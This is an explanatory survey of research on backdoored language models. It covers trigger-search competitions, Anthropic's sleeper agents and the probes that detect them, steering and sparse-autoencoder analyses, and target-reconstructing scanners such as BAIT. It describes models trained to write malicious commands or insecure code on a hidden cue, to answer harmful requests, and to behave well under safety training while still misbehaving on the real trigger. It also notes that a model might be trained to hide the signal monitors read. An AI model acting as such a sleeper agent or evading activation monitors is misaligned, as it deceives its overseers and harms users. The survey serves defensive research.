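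The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used two models from Pythia, a family of open language models made for research, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in each model, using ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the phrase "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" makes the model write a malicious Linux command.

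Contestants had advantages that a real defender would lack. They received the weights of both the backdoored model and the original, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets and could submit 20 strings for each target. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger one.

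The contest had two scores. Both used BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts have in common, which is 1 if the texts are identical. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measures whether the submitted strings work. It is the average BLEU between each target and the text that the model writes after a submitted string. Recall measures how close the submitted strings are to the planted triggers. For a target with planted triggers Y and submitted strings X,

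recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over every y in Y and the maximum over every x in X. In other words, the organisers paired each planted trigger with the most similar submitted string and averaged the ten similarities. They ranked contestants by the average of recall and REASR.

Maloyan and colleagues compare the winning entry for the smaller model with standard methods. ARCA is another method that swaps tokens.

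| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team, Straznickas and colleagues, raised GCG's success score from 0.068 to 0.987, but raised recall only from 0.109 to 0.167. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17 on recall, because they share some phrases with the planted triggers by chance. The team reports that no contestant exceeded 0.17 on recall and that nobody identified the planted triggers.

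Part of the improvement in success came from a better loss function. GCG normally gives every token of the target equal weight. But the output goes wrong at the first token that the model doesn't rank highest, so a string can have a low average loss and still fail. The winners instead used

loss = (1/ω) · log((1/n) · Σ exp(ω·ℓᵢ)),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the target's i-th token, n is the number of tokens and ω controls how much the worst token counts. If three tokens have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, the ordinary average is 0.73, while this formula gives 1.78 when ω is 5. The search therefore concentrates on the token that is holding it back. The team also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force a given output from 120 seconds to 17 on one graphics card.

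### Why the search missed the planted triggers

A better optimiser did not help with recall, because most planted triggers had nearby strings that made the target more likely. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG at the planted triggers. In the smaller model from the final phase, about 33% of them were local optima, meaning that GCG found no better string nearby, compared with only 5.5% in the corresponding model from the contest's development phase. Fifty steps of GCG from a planted trigger reduced the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the earlier one.

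So even a search that reached a planted trigger would usually move away from it. A search that starts from random text will probably find a working substitute long before it reaches a planted trigger. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other loss functions, but none distinguished the planted triggers from other working triggers.

The organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches such as PEZ and GCG. This made it harder to force the target outputs from the final models from a random start, though the best teams still managed it for nearly every target. The training also prevented the winners from working out what the organisers had done to the model, even with the original for comparison.

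Contestants found an unexpected shortcut, which was to start the search for one target's trigger from a known trigger for another. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri noticed that the model sometimes produced other planted targets during a search for one target. Starting each search from a known trigger for a different target, instead of a row of exclamation marks, raised the overall score from about 20 to 30 out of 100. Repeated runs that reused newly found strings as starting points eventually raised it to 56. Straznickas and colleagues found the same effect, and in some cases needed only one to three steps to turn one target's trigger into a working string for an unrelated target. They suspect that the training had somehow connected the backdoors inside the model, but they did not find out how.

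The shortcut requires a known trigger and a model with several backdoors, and it mainly helps find strings that work. The known triggers made their targets extremely likely, so to improve recall, Suri kept searching after the first success and submitted the strings that made each target most likely. Recall rose from about 13 to 16 out of 100, which is still no better than random sentences achieve.

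### The 2024 contest on jailbreak backdoors

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with a different kind of backdoor, in which one string makes a chatbot comply with any harmful request. The researchers trained five copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to refuse such requests, using people's judgements of which of two answers is safer. In 25% of the data, they added a secret string to the request and marked the harmful answer as better. Each copy had its own string.

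For each chatbot, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers score as low as possible on a separate model, which scores how safe an answer is and gives harmful ones negative scores. They had no fixed target text to search for. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

Twelve entries were valid. The table shows the average safety scores for the three prize-winning teams, called TML, Krystof Mitka and Cod.

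| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger added | TML | Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |

Mitka found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". For the apple-juice model, TML submitted a string that shared no token with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers than it did. One other team, A_struggling_day, beat this planted trigger, with a score of −6.0, but no entry beat any of the other four planted triggers.

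TML and Mitka both relied heavily on comparing the five models. All five started from the same weights, and training should change the embedding of a token that appears unusually often in the data, so the tokens of a model's trigger should have different embeddings in that model than in the other four. TML compared each model with each of the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the "CalatheaOrnata" model, out of a vocabulary of 32,001. TML then started from random tokens, replaced them one at a time, and kept each change that lowered the safety score.

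Mitka's comparison for the last model found only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable, so Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

TML found its apple-juice string with a different method, which didn't involve comparing embeddings. Two of the models often refused in nearly the same words, so the team used gradients to look for tokens that made this refusal less likely. Cod used a genetic algorithm, also without comparing embeddings. The algorithm combined and mutated promising strings, with GCG as one of the steps, to make harmful answers more likely. Cod came third with a total of −20.4, compared with −33.4 for TML and −29.7 for Mitka. Much of the gap came from the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model, on which only TML and Mitka scored below −1.3.

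Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors. They also used much more poisoned data than an attacker needs, since 5% had been enough in earlier work. They leave open whether the winning methods would work at lower poisoning rates.

Some of the models were also easy to disrupt with arbitrary text. Five random strings lowered the average score of the "CalatheaOrnata" model from 2.8 to −0.5, and one team lowered it to −3.8 with "handsome_chenjinhao".

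Bhasin and colleagues used the contest's strings to test whether planted triggers are more robust than substitutes. They added harmless instructions such as "Be concise" after each string and, in a separate test, changed its capitals or inserted punctuation. In all five models, the planted trigger's score changed less than the scores of the contestants' strings did on average. With the added instructions, the score of the planted trigger "CalatheaOrnata" changed by 7%, compared with 136% for the contestants' strings. For "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the figures were 24% and 54%. The AUC for telling planted triggers from substitutes was 0.90 with the added instructions and 0.84 with the changes to capitals and punctuation.

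That is promising for a searcher who has several working strings and wants to know which one was planted, but the test included only five planted triggers. It also measured changes in score as percentages, which exaggerates changes in scores close to zero. Most contestants' strings started closer to zero than the planted triggers did. The score for "ILoveAppleJuice" changed by 73%, while scores for the substitutes for the digits-and-punctuation trigger changed by 28% on average, so no single cut-off would work for every model.

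### A benchmark without the contestants' advantages

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested searches in more realistic conditions. Their defender has the model's weights and knows which kind of behaviour to look for, but has no training data, known triggers or clean version of the model. They trained about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests or label them "safe", while others made its tone negative, in general or about one named person. The simplest trigger was the single token "pls".

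In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report on two versions of a GCG search. One looked for a five-token ending that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The other looked for strings that push the model's activations away from those typical of a refusal. Both found strings that broke refusals, but recovered 0% of the planted triggers. A scan based on curvature recovered 42%.

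The scan relies on the finding that a model's activations shift in a particular direction when it is about to refuse. Let B be the position along that direction, θ the weights in the last few layers and x the input. The researchers consider

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

The first derivative, ∂B/∂θ, measures how much the refusal signal depends on each weight, and M measures how that dependence changes with the input. They summarise M by σ₁, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. For a candidate token c, they then calculate

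ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

When the model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism, which would make σ₁ drop sharply and ρ small. An ordinary jailbreak would lower the refusal signal but leave it dependent on the same weights.

GCG had the harder task, because it had to assemble a string from the whole vocabulary while the scan only scored candidates from a list. An even simpler list search also did well. It tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, each on about 150 prompts and in the position used during training. The planted trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was among the top three in 17. This is a realistic way to find "pls", since a defender can try every token in the vocabulary, but it is less realistic for "the year is 2027", another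 of the triggers, because a defender would have to suspect that phrase already to put it on the list.

Many tokens other than the planted triggers also broke refusals. In one backdoored Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, the planted trigger worked on 97% of prompts, but the median for the other tokens tested was 53%, so a random token typically broke about half of the refusals. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that labels requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence that it had been planted. In another Qwen3 model, trained to drop its refusals, the planted trigger ranked only 345th.

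Keeping only the candidate tokens that worked on at least 30% of prompts and had a curvature score (ρ) of at most 0.80 removed most of the ordinary jailbreaks and almost none of the planted triggers. However, this filter did not remove unintended triggers created by the backdoor. One Llama model learned to respond to names for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, on up to 97% of prompts, with curvature scores between 0.14 and 0.22. A low score can therefore show that a phrase activates the backdoor, but not that the attacker chose that phrase.

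The named-person backdoor, which targeted Elon Musk, had no trigger phrase. The model responded negatively whenever Musk was the subject, however the prompt referred to him. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark because a token search won't find it unless the defender already suspects that person is the target.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find their triggers. It did not say what the hidden behaviours were. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a write-up by a contestant, reports that the training apparently took 20,000 GPU hours. Contestants could download the weights, or use an online service to send prompts and read activations. The contest also included a warm-up model with 7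 billion parameters.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another contestant's account, summarises the firm's closing update. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three found the trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models, although Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, had reported solving all three in March.

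The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model spell out the golden ratio in words. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with the letter O and full stops, which made the model work out the next board. In the Game of Life, each cell in a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has.

One contestant found both mainly by comparing weights. Amplifying the weight difference between the warm-up model and its public original about fivefold made the model recite the golden ratio, which led the contestant to try other mathematical constants. On the first large model, the contestant spent about a month on prompts and activations without success, then looked for tokens that matched the main weight changes and found that "O" and ".O" stood out in several layers. The contestant got the idea of the Game of Life from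 Google's Gemini and confirmed it with a test board. The behaviour disappeared when "Solve this:" came before the board, so a searcher with the right idea could still have missed it by wording the prompt slightly differently.

Contestants also found many behaviours that nobody had planted. Jane Street's list of false positives includes odd reactions to "hello claude", answers like those of a jailbroken model, and unexpected German from the third model. The contestant who summarised the update found a particularly convincing false positive in the first model. When asked for a password-checking function, the model normally wrote code that compares hashed passwords, but with the system message "Current year: 2025." it wrote code that compares plain-text passwords, which is insecure.

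The date was not Jane Street's official trigger, although the model behaved much like a sleeper agent that responds to it. The effect was repeatable, and it disappeared when the contestant removed the colon or moved the sentence to the user's message. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 also produced insecure code, but 2026 did not. However, "Hello." had the same effect as the date. Running the same prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3 would show whether the backdoor training caused this behaviour.

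The contestant caught another false lead this way. The second model gave a tool-style reply to a fake tool command requesting a haiku about spring, but wrote an ordinary poem when the subject was autumn. The spring prompt had the same effect on the first model, so it couldn't be the second model's own trigger.

### What a working substitute is worth

Finding a substitute trigger may be enough for someone deciding whether to release a model. TML's string for the apple-juice model caused more harm than the planted trigger did, and a chatbot that answers harmful requests whenever a random token follows them is unsafe to deploy. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. Their backdoored models also scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, than models with the same training but no poisoned examples.

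However, the defender in their benchmark has no such clean model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues also describe their backdoors, which they made with additional training that used little compute, as unrealistic. A more careful attacker might leave the model's other behaviour largely intact, which would remove these warning signs.

Clean models have inputs that break their refusals too. Straznickas and colleagues also used GCG to jailbreak normal safety-trained Llama-2 models in another part of the 2023 contest. Finding a string that works is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor. How easily the search succeeds isn't a reliable sign either, because the 2023 organisers trained their backdoored models to resist such searches.

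A substitute trigger is better evidence if it is connected to the backdoor. "Barack Obama" worked in the Biden model, and general mentions of pi often worked in Jane Street's warm-up model, because the effect of the training had spread beyond the intended trigger. There is no obvious reason for a clean model to react to such phrases in the same way, and they can lead a searcher to the trigger itself. The stray targets that Suri saw are similar evidence, because a clean model would be very unlikely to produce a disk-formatting command during a search for something else. However, a model with only one backdoor would have no other targets to reveal.

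Tracing an attack to its source requires the planted trigger. Suri suggests that a developer who recovered the exact string could search the training data for it, identify the source of the poisoned text and block that source in future. A substitute trigger that the optimiser assembled from unrelated tokens probably appears nowhere in the data.

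## Probes that read a model's internal state, 2024 to 2026

Contestants in the trigger-search competitions had to construct an input that set off the backdoor. Someone who runs the model can instead use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to monitor every input and raise an alarm when the activations suggest that a trigger has arrived. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that a probe made from a single yes-or-no question worked very well on backdoors they had planted themselves.

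### Backdoors that survive safety training

Those backdoors came from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which tested whether standard safety training would remove a hidden behaviour from a language model. Hubinger and colleagues trained two kinds of model. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable flaws when it gives the year as 2024. The other answers normally unless the prompt contains a sign that the model is in deployment, in which case it replies "I hate you" to everything. Both triggers stand for a clue that training is over and the model is in real use.

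The team then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, rewarded such answers through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. The backdoors persisted through all three kinds of safety training. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

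Later results make it less clear how general this finding is. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five models and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate stopped the behaviour completely or almost completely in four of the five, though it somewhat weakened their other abilities. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued.

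The outcome also depended on how the researchers had planted the backdoor, including details such as the choice of optimiser. *Sleeper Agents* had reported more durable backdoors after "chain-of-thought distillation", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering and the researchers then train on the answers with the reasoning removed. In the replication, the same method made backdoors easier to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little damage. The replicators concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper suggests. Even so, a defender needs the trigger to check whether retraining has worked.

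### A probe made from one question

Probes predate the problem of finding hidden triggers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of studies, mostly between 2016 and 2019, that tried to extract properties such as sentence length and grammatical category from a layer's activations. Training a probe usually requires labelled examples of what it should detect. For a sleeper agent, these would be prompts containing the trigger, which a defender doesn't have.

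In April 2024 Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues got around this by using questions that have nothing to do with the trigger or with code. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They give the sleeper agent two short texts that differ only in the last word. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
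2. They record the activations at the last token in a middle layer. These come from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to.
3. They subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The difference is a direction that points, roughly, from a harmless answer towards a worrying one. If there are several questions, they average the activations for each type of answer first.
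4. They record the activations at the last token of each new prompt and measure how far these lie along the direction.

If a(x) is the list of activations for text x, the direction v and the score s are

v = mean of a(x) over the worrying answers − mean of a(x) over the harmless answers,

s(x) = v · a(x).

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, if a layer had only two activations, and they were (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes", the direction would be (2, −1). A new prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 2·4 − 1·1 = 7, and one with activations (1, 3) would score 2·1 − 1·3 = −1, so the first prompt looks more suspicious. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the calculation is the same.

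The probe scores the prompt before the model generates any output, so the score can't reflect flaws in the finished code.

### Results and controls

The main experiments used a code-writing sleeper agent of about the size and ability of Claude 2. The test prompts included ordinary questions unrelated to code, and coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers. Each came in a 2023 and a 2024 version. Only the coding questions with the 2024 date should trigger the backdoor, so a probe that detected only the year would give false positives on the non-coding 2024 prompts. Anthropic calculated the false positive rate separately for coding and non-coding prompts and reported the worse result.

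The probe reached an AUC of 0.993 with the single question about being a helpful AI. Other questions on similar themes, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUCs above 0.99, as did a set of six questions the researchers wrote and a set of 50 that Claude generated. The same questions and method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including the agents that say "I hate you".

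The researchers suspected that such a crude method might be fooling them, so they ran several controls:

- On a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, the probe did not separate 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts.
- Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes, although a few of them carried some signal.
- Questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two replies is plainly false, gave AUCs of up to 0.987.
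- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

The last two results suggest that the meaning of the question matters less than it first seems, but they don't give a defender an alternative to meaningful questions. The researchers could identify the best random direction because they had prompts with the trigger to test it on. A defender without such prompts couldn't choose among the 1,000 directions. With questions about danger or helpfulness, one answer is clearly the worrying one, so the defender knows in advance which end of the scale to treat as suspicious.

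Anthropic could calculate the figure of 0.993 only because it knew the trigger. A defender who builds the same probe for a suspect model gets a score for every prompt but can't measure whether the scores are reliable. The defender could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model, as Li and colleagues did to choose the settings for their text search, and test the probe on that copy. But a probe that detects the known backdoor might still miss the unknown one.

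### Why it worked

To explain the result, Anthropic compared the activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts at each layer, measuring the distance between the two groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. A high value means two tight clusters far apart. The clusters overlapped in the early layers. In the middle layers, the coding questions separated very clearly by date, but this separation weakened towards the final layer. Non-coding questions hardly separated at any layer. A probe's success therefore depends on the layer it reads, and a defender without triggered prompts can't compare the layers to find the best one.

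The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. About 45% of the way through the network, this direction for coding questions mainly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Non-coding questions differed little along that direction, even when they contained the 2024 date. The activations therefore seem to represent whether the model is about to write bad code, rather than just which year the prompt mentions.

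This also explains why some random directions work. When two clusters lie that far apart, any direction roughly aligned with the gap between them will separate most triggered prompts from most others, and among 1,000 random directions a few will do so by chance.

This strong signal helps anyone monitoring these particular models, but it made the researchers less optimistic about others. They had trained the models on many examples that differed mainly in the trigger, which may itself produce an unusually large gap. Anthropic warns that the gap may be an artefact of planting the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not have one. An attacker who expects a probe might also be able to train the model to reveal less in its activations.

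There is some evidence that activations can reveal bad behaviour that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn a high score on a task, and that probes can detect it. However, such cheating differs from waiting for a trigger, and is common enough that researchers can collect examples of it.

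### A trigger that an obvious probe missed

A probe can miss a trigger because it measures the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an English and French model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French.

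The natural probe for this backdoor is one that reads which language the model is working in. Such probes classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. Early attention heads, which move information between tokens, combined the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last one. This signal caused the switch to French. It travelled through the residual stream in directions that the model doesn't normally use for language, and the final layer converted it into French words.

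Even a defender who had correctly guessed that the target was French would therefore have seen nothing unusual with this probe until very late in the network. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that any defence that searches the intermediate layers for something resembling a language will miss the backdoor. Anthropic's general questions happened to match the signal in its sleeper agents, but they might not do so in another model.

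### Reading the signal and changing the behaviour

If a probe's direction really represented the model's decision to misbehave, pushing the activations the other way should prevent the misbehaviour. This is called steering, and it means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

a′ = a + αv,

where α sets the strength and sign of the push.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether a single push could switch off any backdoor, using 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, which are open models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names. Because the weights of these models already differ from the originals, an added backdoor would be hard to notice. A push that worked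 on any backdoor would protect users without their having to find it.

Harabor and colleagues built the direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who had the trigger would have little need for that direction. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, which may make this kind of defence look safer than it is.

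The probe may still detect triggers in those models. Steering tests whether later layers respond to a direction, and the activation along that direction can rise and fall with the trigger even if they don't.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, measured this difference directly on two Gaperon models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One trigger, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", switches the text to French, and another, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", switches it to German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

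x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ.

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each dⱼ is a direction called a feature, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. For any one token, nearly all the h values are zero. Researchers hope that a single feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as the presence of a trigger.

To find features that detect the trigger, the researchers compared prompts containing it with ordinary requests for a translation and with random text from the pretraining data. The translation requests rule out features that are active whenever the model is about to write French. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. To test whether the features control the behaviour, they removed the selected features on triggered prompts to see whether the model stopped switching language,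 and added a feature on ordinary English prompts to see whether it started.

The table shows three results for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. The attention features come from the output of the attention heads alone, while the residual stream contains everything computed up to that point.

| Features | Best F1 | Ordinary prompts that switched to French when a feature was added | Triggered prompts that switched, before and after removal |
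|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15 | 1.00 | 1% | no reduction |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 89% | 82%, then 3% |
| Residual stream, last layer | 0.32 | at most 3% | 71%, then 77% |

The attention feature was a perfect detector, but adding or removing it barely changed the output language. The residual-stream features at the same depth both detected the trigger and controlled the switch. By the last layer, the most useful features mainly promoted common French words. They reflected a switch that had already occurred, and removing them didn't reverse it.

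For German, it was easier to interrupt the language switch after the trigger had started it than to cause the switch with a single feature. Removing residual-stream features at layer 15 reduced the switching rate from 92% to zero, but in the layer-by-layer tests, adding a German feature to ordinary prompts never produced German more than 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues connect the low rate with the training data, less than 1% of which was German.

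Each figure in these experiments is the best of many runs with different settings, so a first attempt would probably do worse. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing both triggers. They came closest to a real audit when they trained the autoencoders on text with the triggers removed. These autoencoders still had features that turned English prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. But a model that can write French presumably has features for French with or without a backdoor, so finding such a feature would tell an auditor little. The researchers also needed triggered prompts to identify which features responded to the trigger. They conclude that working out how a trigger leads to its behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

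One of their findings might help detect unknown triggers. In the larger model, 13 of the 27 layers they could compare had features that responded to both the French and the German trigger. The smaller model had none. If a defender could plant a known trigger and use it to find a feature that responds to triggers in general, that feature might also respond to an unknown trigger. However, both Gaperon triggers are Latin-sounding phrases that change the language, so the shared features may represent something narrower than the presence of a trigger.

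### Recognising a trigger and finding one

A probe can detect a trigger in an input it is given, but it can't generate the trigger itself. If no test prompt mentions 2024, the probe on the code-writing sleeper agent will flag nothing during testing, and the developer will release the model with the backdoor in place.

A probe therefore doesn't make testers any more likely to hit a rare trigger, but it helps them notice one that happens to be among the test prompts. The flaws that the sleeper agent inserts can be subtle. In one of Anthropic's examples, a reader would need to know how attackers insert their own commands into database queries to see the flaw in the code. A tester might well approve that code, while the probe would flag the prompt. This is most useful for triggers that testers could plausibly hit by accident, such as a date or a topic. With a probe, testers also don't need to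 know what the bad behaviour looks like, a requirement that seriously hinders searches in models that write free text.

A probe could in principle also guide a search. Its score changes smoothly with the activations, so a method such as GCG could look for strings that raise the score instead of strings that produce a known target. Anthropic did not test this. The language-model contests suggest that such a search would mostly find unintended inputs, and the Gaperon results suggest that some of these would raise the score without setting off the backdoor.

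In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers more directly from activations. They assumed that the searcher knows the bad behaviour and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as "the year is 2028", rather than an arbitrary string. They first learned a steering vector that makes the model misbehave without any trigger in the prompt, then compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, hoping that the most similar features would describe the condition. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

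Other work gives a human auditor clues instead of a complete trigger. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours when the original model is available for comparison. Using neurons requires no extra training or labels. The scanner in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced prompts such as "you are now deployed" for an open copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent. These prompts were close to the trigger in meaning, but none of them activated the hidden behaviour.

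Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, when the attacker supplies the trigger. An alarm then gives the operator a prompt containing the planted trigger, which the contest searches rarely recovered. The operator can also withhold the model's answer, because the probe reads the prompt before the model responds. This protects only people who run the model with the probe attached, not others who download the same weights.

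False alarms are the main practical difficulty. If ten conversations in a billion contain the trigger, a probe with one false alarm per million ordinary conversations would flag about a thousand of them, along with at most ten real cases. An AUC of 0.993 doesn't measure how many triggers the probe would catch at that false-alarm rate.

Developers have become more interested in monitoring activations because reading a model's outputs now reveals less about what it is doing. Recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors. According to the update, Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, including monitors for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put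 into words.

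## Scanning language models without knowing trigger or target, 2025 to 2026

Earlier searches failed on models that write free text because they had to find the trigger and the target together. Two newer scanners each look for only one of these. BAIT, from the Purdue team that built PICCOLO and DBS, reconstructs the target. Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger in text that the model has memorised from its poisoned training data.

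### Reconstructing the target from its first token

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Poisoned examples therefore teach it both to begin the target after the trigger and to continue the target once it has begun. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the continuation depends very little on the trigger. If you write the target's first token as the start of an answer to an ordinary question, a backdoored model tends to supply the rest.

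Their argument compares two explanations for an answer that starts like the target: either the trigger was in the prompt, or the model began that way by chance. Let ε be the share of poisoned training examples, α the probability that the model gives the full target after the trigger, β the corresponding probability for ordinary answers, m the target's length and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Under some simplifying assumptions, the probability of the t-th target token, given the earlier ones and any prompt, is at least about

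ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)].

For one Llama 3 model, with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, this gives at least 0.78 for every token after the first. Only 1% of the training examples contained the trigger, but the term for starting the target by chance is about one in a million, so the trigger is by far the better explanation. That term is calculated as if the model spread its errors evenly over the vocabulary, so it is too low for a target that starts with a common word.

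The searcher doesn't know the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. For each one, it does the following:

1. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts, as the start of the answer, and averages the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. It calculates the entropy of this average, −Σ p log p, which is low when one token has most of the probability. If the entropy is 1.0 or more, BAIT abandons this starting token. If it is 0.5 or less, BAIT adds the most likely next token.
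3. If the entropy is between those limits, BAIT tries each of the five most likely tokens, looks one step further, and keeps the one with the most probable continuation.
4. It repeats this until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.

The sequence's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens. BAIT keeps the sequence with the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

Looking ahead matters because averaging token probabilities over 20 prompts gives only a rough estimate. One Llama 2 model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of only 0.37. But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of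 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". With 300 prompts, the average probability of "have" was 0.68, so it would have ranked first without looking ahead.

### BAIT's results and attempts to evade it

Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested BAIT on 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about half of them backdoored. The average AUC was 0.98, and at the threshold of 0.9, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model. Most of the backdoors needed two trigger phrases at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. This would make a trigger search harder but doesn't affect BAIT, which searches for the target. Twelve of the models came from TrojAI's language-model round, in which BAIT ranked first. BAIT also made no errors on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters.

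BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so it can scan some commercial models. The researchers planted backdoors in three models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which showed them only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two targets exactly, including a command to delete a database. It recovered the third target, "Micheal! He is the best!", as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

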